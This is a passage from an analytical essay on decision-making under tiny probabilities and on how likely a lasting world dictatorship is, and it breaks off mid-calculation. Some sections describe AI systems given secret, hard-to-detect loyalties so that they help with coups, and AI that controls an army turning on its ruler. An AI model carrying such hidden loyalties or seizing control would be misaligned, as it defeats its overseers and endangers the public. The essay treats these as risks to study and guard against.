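In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes replacing expected value with a much weaker requirement, under which people have to reject an option only if another one stochastically dominates it. In an example from Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value*, two options each save either one life or two, and the one with a 60 per cent chance of saving two dominates the one with a 50 per cent chance. Wilkinson used the same principle to defend fanaticism.

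On its own, this requirement gives little guidance. The institute's project doesn't dominate ordinary charity, because ordinary charity saves 333 people for certain and the project probably saves nobody. But a 99 per cent chance of saving a million people wouldn't dominate ordinary charity either, and refusing that chance would be absurd.

Tarsney's solution relies on background uncertainty, which Wilkinson also used. This is uncertainty about events beyond the donor's control. A young woman choosing a pension fund faces it too, because she cares about her total wealth at 65 but doesn't know what her other assets will be worth by then.

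With enough background uncertainty of the right shape, the 99 per cent chance of saving a million people dominates and the donor has to take it. Tarsney shows that such uncertainty can make any option dominate one with a lower expected value, but that this takes much more uncertainty when the advantage depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

On the heavy-tailed bell curve that Wilkinson used, uncertainty with a scale of 333 ÷ 10⁻⁹, or about 330 billion lives, is enough to force the donor to fund the institute. That is roughly three times the number of people who have ever lived. A donor who is much less uncertain may refuse. According to *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, Tarsney has suggested that the practical boundary may be odds of around one in a billion, which would put the institute's request at the boundary.

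Below that boundary, Tarsney's rule allows donors to refuse but doesn't require them to. An institute with a truly hopeless project can still look for donors who choose to pay, and those donors will have done nothing irrational under the rule. The same freedom can also lead a donor to save fewer people. Suppose a donor isn't uncertain enough for the institute's project to dominate. They may move their $1 million from a charity that would save 333 people to the institute, and then from the institute to a charity that would save 300. Neither switch breaks the rule, but together they result in 33 more deaths.

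### The rules on the institute's request

Following expected value without limit doesn't prevent sure losses either. For example, someone who does so would pay a fee to exchange any prize from a St Petersburg gamble for another such gamble. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that fanatics also face the more general problems that people raise against those who reject fanaticism. If so, the possibility of a money pump is a weaker reason to prefer expected value than it first appears.

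| Rule | Decision on the $1 million request | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse anyone who profits from the story | Refuse | Demands that exist only because people pay | Ignores real dangers if their advocates need money |
| Leverage penalty | Refuse without evidence | Larger numbers with no better evidence | Can make strong evidence useless; small requests succeed unless there is also a complexity penalty |
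| Simple threshold rule | Refuse if the threshold is above one in a billion | Every chance below the threshold | Depends on how people divide outcomes; allows money pumps |
| Limit on value | Refuse if the limit is below about 330 billion lives | Stakes that grow without end | Extra lives and extra victims hardly count near the limit |
| Kelly criterion | Refuse unless the donor has over $1 quadrillion | Large payments for unlikely rewards | Huge payments to avoid unlikely losses |
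| Stochastic dominance | Free to refuse if background uncertainty is small enough | The duty to accept extreme long shots | Never requires a refusal on grounds of tiny odds; depends on facts that the choice can't affect |

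## How likely a lasting world dictatorship is

The institute's request was hard to judge because its project had only a one-in-a-billion chance of working. If the danger itself is a few per cent likely, much of the dispute about tiny probabilities does not apply to it. People can take a 5 per cent risk seriously without a theory of fanaticism, even if a particular precaution would do little to reduce it. So two people who agree about expected value can still disagree completely about whether to worry about a world dictator.

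### Four steps

For someone to rule the world for good through molecular nanotechnology, four things have to happen. The probabilities below are only illustrations, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. Someone builds factories that can make more factories (0.2).
2. One group gains a decisive lead over everyone else (0.1).
3. The group uses its lead to take over the world (0.3).
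4. Its rule lasts (0.2).

The product is

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0012,

or 0.12 per cent. That is more than a million times as likely as one in a billion, and too high for even Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 to exclude.

But all four numbers are guesses, and the errors multiply. If each is three times too low, the true probability is 3⁴ = 81 times higher, or 9.7 per cent; if each is three times too high, it is about 1 in 67,500. Anyone who would act on the first figure but ignore the second can't use this calculation to decide what to do.

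The extremes are less likely than the middle. Suppose each guess is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, and the errors are independent. There is then only a 1 in 8 chance that all four go the same way, and a 3 in 8 chance that they cancel exactly. However, the high errors add more than the low ones take away. Each step is on average (3 + 1/3)/2 = 5/3 times as likely as the guess, which makes the whole scenario (5/3)⁴, or about 7.7 times, as likely. Someone who is uncertain in this way should believe a figure of 0.9 per cent. (If the four numbers were already averages over all this uncertainty, they need no correction.)

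The calculation also covers only one route to a lasting dictatorship. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare's 2024 profile for 80,000 Hours readers choosing careers, describes several. A state could conquer its rivals with advanced AI, governments could peacefully give power to an international body that a tyrant later captures, or the leader of a democracy could use AI to end democratic rule. There will also be routes that nobody has thought of. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would come to control the Middle East and North Africa. A forecaster who considered only the obvious candidates, Persia and the Byzantine Empire, would have missed the rise of Islam.

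If there were four other routes, each with a probability of 0.12 per cent and no overlap, the total would be 0.6 per cent, but real routes do overlap. The profile's own rough estimate for the next century is about 0.3 per cent, the product of a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone then tries, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed. Adding this to the 0.12 per cent for nanotechnology would count some futures twice, because the technology in the estimate's first step could include self-copying factories.

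### A factory without suppliers

The second step, a decisive lead, is the least likely of the four on these figures. In a 2008 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky asked why no country or company had used a lead in computing to take over the world, even though people use computers to design better computers. He answered that every computer maker depends on others. A firm with brilliant software still has to buy chips and electricity, so it can't improve faster than its suppliers, and its rivals can buy from the same suppliers.

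Molecular nanotechnology could remove that dependence. A factory that builds from atoms could make its own spare parts and its own solar cells, and its owner could keep every improvement private. If such factories keep doubling in number, a lead multiplies the owner's strength by

2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

If the number of factories doubles every day, a group that starts a week ahead has 2⁷ = 128 times as many as its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead gives the group only about 18 per cent more. Yudkowsky cited a calculation by Freitas that some self-copying machines could spread across the Earth in two days.

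Yudkowsky then raised several objections to his own scenario. Besides self-copying machines, a would-be ruler needs designs for weapons and surveillance devices, which take a lot of engineering. Self-copying also comes in degrees. A factory might make 90 or 99 per cent of its own parts but still need one expensive chip from outside, so twenty-five competing countries might all be nearly self-sufficient when the first succeeds. They would also still have their nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nobody would get a sudden advantage, mainly because complicated designs are hard to debug. He thought Drexler's *Nanosystems* was suitably cautious except where it assumed that broken components fail visibly, at once and without side effects.

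Yudkowsky's more extreme version adds computer emulations of human researchers. If these run at 10,000 times human speed, a team that is one day ahead gains about 27 years of research before its rivals start, and some of that research could make the emulations faster still. Hanson asked whether this scenario assumes that the team loses little efficiency by making everything on site, that its equipment doubles in much less than a day, and that cheap raw materials let it create more emulations than all its rivals combined. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of material hardly mattered, because a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity might run enough emulations to outnumber the human researchers.

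Hanson's questions show how much the scenario depends on a group losing almost nothing by being self-sufficient. Firms normally buy parts because specialists make them better and more cheaply. If a self-sufficient group grew even slightly more slowly than countries that traded with one another, its lead would shrink. Yudkowsky said he didn't really believe the emulation story, since he expected someone to build a hostile AI on such powerful computers first. His main claim was the more modest one that a race becomes less stable as the competitors make more of their own inputs. That seems right, but it isn't precise enough to settle whether the probability of the second step should be 0.1 or 0.01.

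### From a lead to the whole world

Countries have held large economic or military leads before, and none of these leads produced a world government. According to Assadi, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world's economic output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. At its height, the British Empire held about a quarter of the world's land and people. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world with them. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether Panama could have conquered the world if it had been the only nuclear power.

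Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration today could take a country from 15 per cent of world output to, say, 95 per cent. The British example implies about 76 per cent. Britain's output rose from 1/99 of the rest of the world's to 15/85, a relative increase of about 17 times, and the same increase would take a country from 15 per cent of world output to about 76 per cent. Despite that country's extraordinary lead, the rest of the world would still have nearly a quarter of all output and perhaps a great many nuclear weapons.

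Economic size isn't a reliable guide to who can conquer whom, though. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. A country that found an easy way to block nuclear missiles might also threaten everyone else without its economy growing any faster. The third step therefore depends on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence, which people may not learn until someone has built them.

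### Caplan's 5 per cent

The best-known estimate comes from the economist Bryan Caplan and doesn't depend on nanotechnology. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. A totalitarian government is one that tries to make the whole population completely subservient to the state.

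The main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. In extracts published on Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether their short lives were "inherent or accidental". If such regimes always destroy themselves, a future one is no great threat to humanity's long-term future, but if the earlier ones were unlucky, a later dictator could learn from their mistakes.

He thought the main weakness was succession. Stalin's successors greatly reduced the killing, and after Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let people in China resume relatively normal lives and moved the country towards a market economy. To last, a regime needs each new generation of leaders to be as committed as the first. But while free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what those leaders learn may make them lose faith in the system. A world government would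 have no rivals to keep up with and no better-run country for its officials to envy.

Technology could also help a regime deal with dissent. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, Caplan suggests that the ruling party could use genetic testing to exclude people with a genetic tendency towards critical thinking, or to prevent such people from being born. He thought a secret sceptic would soon have almost no chance of reaching the top. This assumes that genes predict such traits well enough to be useful, and that the party can tell a sceptic from a competent administrator.

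Caplan also explained how his estimate would change in different circumstances:

| What happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1 per cent |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap, and parents remain free to choose | 3 per cent |
| No further information | 5 per cent |
| Genetic screening is cheap, and governments regulate it extensively | 10 per cent |
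| The number of countries falls to one | 25 per cent |

Caplan's estimate varies by a factor of 250 depending on the number of countries. If that number either did not fall or fell to one, his 5 per cent would imply about a 20 per cent chance of a single world state. Many outcomes in between are possible, so the implied chance is probably lower. Someone who considers a single world state very unlikely should therefore give a much lower figure than Caplan, even if they accept all his reasoning about how such a state would behave.

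His 5 per cent covers ten centuries, while the 0.3 per cent from 80,000 Hours covers one. Spread evenly, his figure is about 0.5 per cent per century, which is surprisingly close to the other for two independent guesses. However, his estimate requires a regime to last a thousand years, while the 80,000 Hours estimate requires it to last indefinitely.

Caplan was not alarmed by his own figure, writing on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over such a scenario. He still thought the research was worthwhile, and he used expected value to explain why. If each life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people costs $70 billion, so a book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of eliminating that risk is worth $70,000. This calculation counts only people alive now and doesn't rely on 10¹⁶ future lives.

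### How totalitarian states have ended

| State | Period | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge Cambodia | 1975–1979 | 4 years | Military defeat |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | 12 years | Military defeat |
| Fascist Italy | 1922–1943 | 21 years | The king dismissed Mussolini during an Allied invasion |
| Maoist China | 1949–1976 | 27 years | Mao's successors liberalized the economy; the party still rules |
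| Soviet Union | 1917–1991 | 74 years | Collapse after a new leader's reforms |
| North Korea | 1948–present | 78 years | Still in power |

War brought down three of the five regimes that ended, and a world government would face no foreign armies. The other two changed after a new leader took over, as Caplan's account predicts. North Korea fits his account less well. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, with a rich and free rival across the border, so neither succession nor competition always ends a regime.

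Six cases are too few to rule out much. None of the five regimes that ended reached its hundredth year, but Laplace's rule of succession still gives the next one a 1 in 7 chance of lasting that long. A reader of Caplan's extracts pointed to ancient Egypt as a state that lasted thousands of years with few outside challengers. But Egypt went through some thirty dynasties and several periods of division in that time, so its civilization lasted much longer than any of its governments.

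Lasting for centuries is also much easier than lasting forever. Suppose a regime has a 1 per cent chance of falling in every century. It then has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years, which is all that Caplan's estimate requires. But its chance of surviving for a million years is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

For a world dictatorship to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its risk of falling would have to be about 1 in 14,000 per century. A thousand-year regime would be horrible, but it would take up only a millionth of the billion years in Bostrom's cautious calculation. Most of the expected loss comes from the possibility that some regime becomes almost perfectly stable, so Caplan's 5 per cent can't simply be multiplied by the value of the whole future.

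One participant in an online discussion of permanent totalitarianism doubted that any human dynasty could be so stable, because genes and values drift over thousands of generations and gifted founders tend to have more ordinary descendants. Another participant answered that technology makes evolutionary arguments about the distant future unreliable. The first argument looks strong against a family of human rulers but much weaker against a regime that leaves its decisions to machines.

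### Rulers that don't die

Advanced AI has largely replaced nanotechnology as the focus of this discussion, because it could help with every step after the first. It could give one group a lead, replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, and keep the regime running after the dictator's death. Nanotechnology would then be one of the tools AI helps people invent.

Karnofsky had argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his treatment of this claim "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. He did have some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

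Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later wrote such a report, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which first circulated in 2022. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It argues that an institution staffed by such systems could pursue almost any values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

The argument has three parts. The first is that the founder's values would not be lost. People pass their values on imperfectly, and written constitutions leave much open to interpretation. A founder could instead store a whole artificial mind that can judge new situations, keep copies of it in many places, and use digital error correction to keep them unchanged.

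The second part is that the institution would keep acting on those values. An AI system that learns from experience might gradually change its values. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision, give the copy only the information it needs, and follow its judgement. The institution could also have many copies with slightly different experiences vote. If each of 11 copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of having gone wrong, the majority is wrong only about once in 3,400 votes. But independence matters here as much as it did for Drexler's alternative machine parts, because a flaw in the original system would be present in every copy and voting would not reveal it.

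The third part is that nothing outside would destroy the institution. If it already had unchallenged military and economic power, it could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival or leaving for space. It could survive a large asteroid impact by using energy sources that don't depend on sunlight. The remaining dangers would be powerful aliens and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

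If all this is right, the probability of the fourth step could be much higher than 0.2. But *AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about what would be feasible and says little about what people would choose to do. Its strongest claim assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution, so it takes the second and third steps for granted. It also assumes that people learn how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, which nobody yet knows how to do. If a dictator gave AI systems control of his army before that problem was solved, they might turn on him.

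### Coups with fewer people

Drexler feared that a state with assemblers and robots could do without its workers. Dictators today still depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this check. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks, and identify three dangers:

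- Institutional leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so that a government's own systems turn against it.
- A few people could have sole access to the most powerful systems and use them to plan a coup.

Forethought, the research group that published the study, thinks heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt such a coup. It considers one possible even in an established democracy.

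This makes the third step easier to imagine, since a group with a lead would need far fewer willing accomplices. But a coup wins control of only one country, and its leaders would still have to defeat or intimidate the other nuclear powers. A coup in a small state would hardly affect the chance of world rule. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to them among several parties, and that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* worried that cynical leaders would instead put their own allies in charge of the AI companies, so that any coup would at least come from their side.

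The essay *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* applies the argument to Claude Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model that can help people attack computer systems faster and with less expertise. It predicts that competitors' models, and eventually freely available ones, will catch up quickly. A small group could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment, so a coup would need fewer people.

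That conclusion is plausible for coups, but the opposite may be true of lasting dictatorship. If every group can soon get similar tools, nobody has the sole access that Davidson and colleagues fear, and whoever seizes power can expect others to try the same. The rapid spread of AI could therefore make seizures of power more frequent but the resulting regimes shorter-lived.

### A future that nobody chooses

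Assadi takes this thought much further, arguing that competition may push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He calls this an evolutionary future. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but an area of farmland could feed more people, so farmers tended to win fights over land. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, although no one had decided that humanity should farm.

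Competition could do the same to future societies. Digital minds that spend all their time working might displace those that don't, and settlers who use every resource to reproduce might take over most of space. Even a dictator would have to adopt the practices that win wars or lose to a rival who did.

Assadi thinks only three things could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted, states could coordinate closely enough to do so without one, or defence could become so much easier than attack that each society could safely ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability must be at least

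P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

Assadi doesn't recommend particular numbers. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, for example, give a result of at least 21 per cent. A 20 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first would lower this to about 17 per cent.

On those figures, the chance of a world government is at most 30 per cent. A lasting world dictatorship must be less likely, because a world government could also be democratic or temporary. Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, though the largest political units have grown enormously since hunter-gatherer bands. He points out that a world government could rule for a million years, break up into competing states, and still have lasted for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth becomes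 uninhabitable.

His argument lowers the estimated probability of dictatorship only for people who expect competition to persist. He accepts that AGI might let some group fix its values permanently, for much the same reasons given in *AGI and Lock-in*. An evolutionary future could also be an existential catastrophe if it eliminated most of what makes life valuable, so a lower chance of tyranny doesn't necessarily mean a better future.

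### Evidence that would change the estimate

The four illustrative numbers also indicate which discoveries would matter most. If people learned that one step was certain to happen, the total would rise from 0.12 per cent to the figure in the second column:

| Step | Total if it were certain | Evidence that would raise it | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying factories exist | 0.6 per cent | Machines that make most of their own parts | Repeated failures for the same chemical reason |
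| One group has a decisive lead | 1.2 per cent | A developer that improves quickly without outside suppliers | Rivals that match each advance within months |
| It takes over the world | 0.4 per cent | A reliable defence against nuclear missiles in one country's hands | Cheap defensive weapons that any state can build |
| Its rule lasts | 0.6 per cent | AI systems that keep the same goals through years of learning | Goals that drift despite resets and supervision |

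Learning that a decisive lead was certain would raise the estimate tenfold, more than certainty about any other step would. People can also monitor progress toward such a lead by measuring how far the leading AI developers are ahead of the rest and how much each of them still buys from others.

Permanence is much harder to observe. A ten-year test could show that an AI system's goals are unstable, but even a perfect result would be weak evidence about the next million years. If a thousand copies of a system each ran for ten years with no change in their goals, that would be 10,000 years of experience. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, the risk of drift could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 per year, or about 3 per cent per century. That is hundreds of times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. The institution might correct the drift by resetting its systems, but people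 would have to test those safeguards too.

Caplan's estimate depends on the number of independent countries, which is much easier to count. If there are still as many in a few centuries as there are now, the danger would by his reasoning be well below 5 per cent. A series of mergers into a few large states would be a reason to raise the estimate.

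## When a precaution against one scenario makes the other more likely

Caplan's reasoning implies that a world of many independent countries is fairly safe from a lasting dictatorship, but such a world may be less safe from other dangers. If anyone with a desktop factory could release destructive self-copying machines, every government on Earth would have to prevent it, and one careless government would be enough for disaster. A single authority with cameras everywhere might prevent it, but a would-be dictator would want control of that authority. Anyone who takes both scenarios seriously therefore has to ask whether a precaution against one does more good than harm.

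### A black ball in the urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball would, by default, destroy the civilization that drew it. Nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball only through luck.

Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb, which needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. He imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and someone would soon have rediscovered the method anyway. In Bostrom's optimistic version of the aftermath, people abandon the cities, and the authorities raid homes and execute anyone who has forbidden materials.

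The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of over half of world output for more than a decade. The default condition has three features:

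1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
2. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
3. People have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom sees little hope in changing people's motives. He estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilization with a new weapon, and the number could lie anywhere in a range of several powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would prevent the devastation in about a tenth of cases if the range covers three powers of ten, and in a twentieth if it covers six.

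That leaves policing and global governance. If one person in a million would destroy a city, the police would have to stop about 8,000 people. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. A global authority would also have to prevent states from using dangerous weapons against each other. Bostrom lists atomically precise manufacturing among the technologies that might give states strong reasons to strike first.

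He argues that such policing and governance would together protect the world from most black balls. They are also close to what Drexler thought a tyrant would build.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also takes no position on whether the world should build such a system. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology took hold there, the government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical forum post, defended Bostrom by pointing out that he does discuss these drawbacks.

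More worryingly, he also clarifies that the hypothesis doesn't require the protection to come from a legitimate institution. In theory, one superpower would be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. That would take the world most of the way to a dictatorship, since one group would already have a decisive lead and the means to use it.

Bostrom doubts that governments could compromise by waiting until a black ball appears before they act. The superpowers tried for decades to remove the danger of nuclear war and failed. A surveillance system would take years to build, but the warning might come only days or hours ahead. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but he accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to put the system to full use. One safeguard would be to require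 several independent parties to approve its use.

He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might *reduce* the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse project from starting in a crisis. That is possible, but it depends on the safeguards surviving the crisis. If they didn't, the careful project would have given frightened leaders a finished system that might otherwise have taken them years to build.

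Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without stronger government. Nielsen assumed this for most of his life but now has doubts. Some people argue that if an easy way to destroy the world existed, chance would have produced it already. He answers that chance explores the possible arrangements of matter very slowly, while someone who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, where fire is unknown. Its inhabitants might learn a great deal of chemistry before they realized that a little oxygen and a spark could burn everything. (He has not checked the chemistry in detail.)

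Even so, Nielsen is extremely reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy and suspects there are alternatives. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet such companies have done less harm than he would have predicted. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while guaranteeing everyone's liberties. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so he expects some improvements would be easy.

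The comparison with Apple is only partly reassuring. Nielsen acknowledges that Apple has no power of life and death over him. Apple also has competitors and has to obey the law, whereas a world police force would have no competitors and might control the courts. Nielsen thinks surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is. A monopoly may be easier to supervise, but it also gives a usurper a single organization to capture.

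Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. If he is right, it should have no weight in important decisions under Szabo's rule. But the permanence of a world dictatorship is just as hard to test, so the rule would exclude both the main argument for global policing and the main objection to it.

### Caplan's warning

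On Econlib, Caplan quotes his own argument that people who turn to world government to deal with global catastrophes could easily prepare the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. He thinks the history of totalitarianism supports moderation and inaction. The warning applies even if the founders of a world government are democrats who only want to control dangerous weapons, because no free countries would remain to influence its later leaders.

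A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy cites Caplan and offers a guess that, if a world government formed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent. It argues that even a relatively small chance should make people hesitate to create a world government, because the consequences would be so catastrophic. Supporters of world government can make the same argument about the disasters it would prevent, so the size of the possible loss doesn't show which side is right.

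Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, makes the opposite case. He had argued for a world government in 1978 and had largely held that view since. He thought that people who study catastrophic risks had a libertarian bias and worried about the dangers of government while neglecting those of anarchy. He is right that inaction also has risks, but inaction is much easier to reverse than a world government that has abolished its rivals.

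### One policy with two answers

Suppose a global policing scheme lowers the risk of extinction from 5 to 4 per cent but raises the risk of lasting tyranny from 5 to 7 per cent. Let a good future have a value of 1, extinction a value of 0, and a future under the tyranny a value of t.

| Outcome | Value | Probability without the policy | Probability with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 1 | 90 per cent | 89 per cent |
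| Lasting tyranny | t | 5 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Extinction | 0 | 5 per cent | 4 per cent |

The policy changes the expected value of the future by

(0.89 + 0.07t) − (0.90 + 0.05t) = 0.02t − 0.01.

The policy loses 0.6 per cent of the value of a good future if t is 0.2 and gains 0.6 per cent if t is 0.8. With Bostrom's 10⁵² lives at stake, that is the equivalent of 6 × 10⁴⁹ lives destroyed or saved. Which of these happens depends on t, but nobody has any evidence about its value, and the size of the stakes doesn't help anyone estimate it.

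More generally, if a policy lowers the risk of extinction by e and raises the risk of tyranny by r, the change is

e − r × (1 − t).

On Caplan's figures, a world government would add 20 percentage points to the risk of a thousand-year totalitarian regime. If such a regime left only a fifth of the future's value, world government would have to lower the risk of extinction by 16 percentage points (0.2 × 0.8) to be worthwhile. However, a regime that lasted only a thousand years might leave far more than a fifth, in which case a smaller reduction would be enough.

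The change in the risk of tyranny, r, is uncertain too. If the policing scheme raised that risk only from 5 to 6 per cent, the policy would be worthwhile for any t above zero. If Bostrom is right that a careful early project could make tyranny less likely, r could be negative, and the policy would then lower both risks. But if life under the tyranny were as bad as a good future is good, t would be −1 and the original policy would lose 3 per cent.

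### The argument for rushing AI

Yudkowsky has reversed a recommendation in this way. In 1999 he wanted people to build superintelligent AI quickly, partly as a defence against nanotechnology. He now calls for a halt to the development of such AI.

In 2002 Bostrom also favoured early superintelligence. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A superintelligence could advise on policy and design defences against destructive nanomachines, shortening the period between the first such machines and an adequate defence. But developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He accepted that superintelligence was dangerous too, but said people would have to face those dangers "at some point no matter what".

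Yudkowsky still aims to prevent extinction, but several of his premises have changed. He used to expect dangerous nanotechnology very soon, but in 2026 chemists are still placing pairs of carbon atoms. He also used to think that a superintelligence would probably discover what was right and act on it, but later concluded that it could pursue almost any goal and that nobody knew how to give it a safe one. If more time would help researchers solve that problem, the danger depends on when people face it.

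Some invented numbers show how these changes can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that superintelligence could arrive now or in ten years, that it has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone either way, and that nanotechnology has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in each year of waiting. Humanity's chance of survival is 80 per cent if people rush and

0.98¹⁰ × 0.8 ≈ 65 per cent

if they wait. Now suppose that the yearly risk from nanotechnology is only 0.01 per cent and that ten years of research would reduce the risk from AI to 15 per cent. Waiting then gives about an 85 per cent chance of survival, so it is better by 5 percentage points.

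Enforcing the halt could also concentrate power. When Bostrom considered nanotechnology in 2002, he wanted thorough monitoring of assemblers and thought a coalition should be ready to use force against a country that refused to join. An effective worldwide halt to AI would probably need similar powers, which might give one group the authority to police the world. Anyone who worries about dictatorship has to compare that risk with the risk that rushing gives a different group a superintelligence with which to rule the world.

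### When the reasons don't cancel

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways of being clueless about the consequences of an action. The first is simple cluelessness. Helping a stranger across the road may change when people meet and which children they conceive, and one of those children might become a tyrant. But there is no more reason to expect a tyrant from helping than from not helping, so the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value and needn't affect the decision.

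Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons for and against an action but no good way to weigh them. Global policing is a clear case because it could stop a terrorist with a self-copying weapon but could also entrench a dictator, and nobody has grounds for treating the two effects as equal.

One response is to use a range of estimates for t instead of a single number. If t could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the effect of the policy runs from a loss of 0.6 per cent to a gain of 0.6 per cent, so neither adopting nor rejecting it is clearly better. Ordinary benefits are too small to settle the choice. Even if the policy were also certain to save all eight billion people now alive, the range would still run from a loss of about 6 × 10⁴⁹ lives to a gain of about 6 × 10⁴⁹.

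Relying on a single best guess for t gives an arbitrary answer. At t = 0.5 the policy makes no difference, at 0.51 it saves the equivalent of 2 × 10⁴⁸ lives, and at 0.49 it destroys as many. A government could instead decide by the effects on people now alive, which are easier to predict, but if it believes that future lives count equally, it would be leaving out nearly everything it cares about.

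### Whether a cautious person should prefer extinction

Someone who dislikes risk might hope that caution would settle the matter. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows that it could lead somewhere much worse. He imagines four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life:

| Future | Value | Probability |
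|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | Nearly 99 per cent |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 per cent |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

In the miserable future, most people suffer constantly for a billion years, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. A donor can give to a fund that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to one that raises it by the same amount by working toward a peaceful, painless end to humanity. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so preventing extinction adds about a billion happy years to the expected value.

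Pettigrew then replaces expected value with a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak, which lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In his version, the rule raises the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome to the power of 1.5. Someone with this attitude would rather see 36 new species of bird for certain than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none, which is not especially timid. The weight on the best future falls from 10⁻⁵ to

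(10⁻⁵)¹·⁵ ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁸,

while the weight on the worst future rises from 10⁻⁷ to

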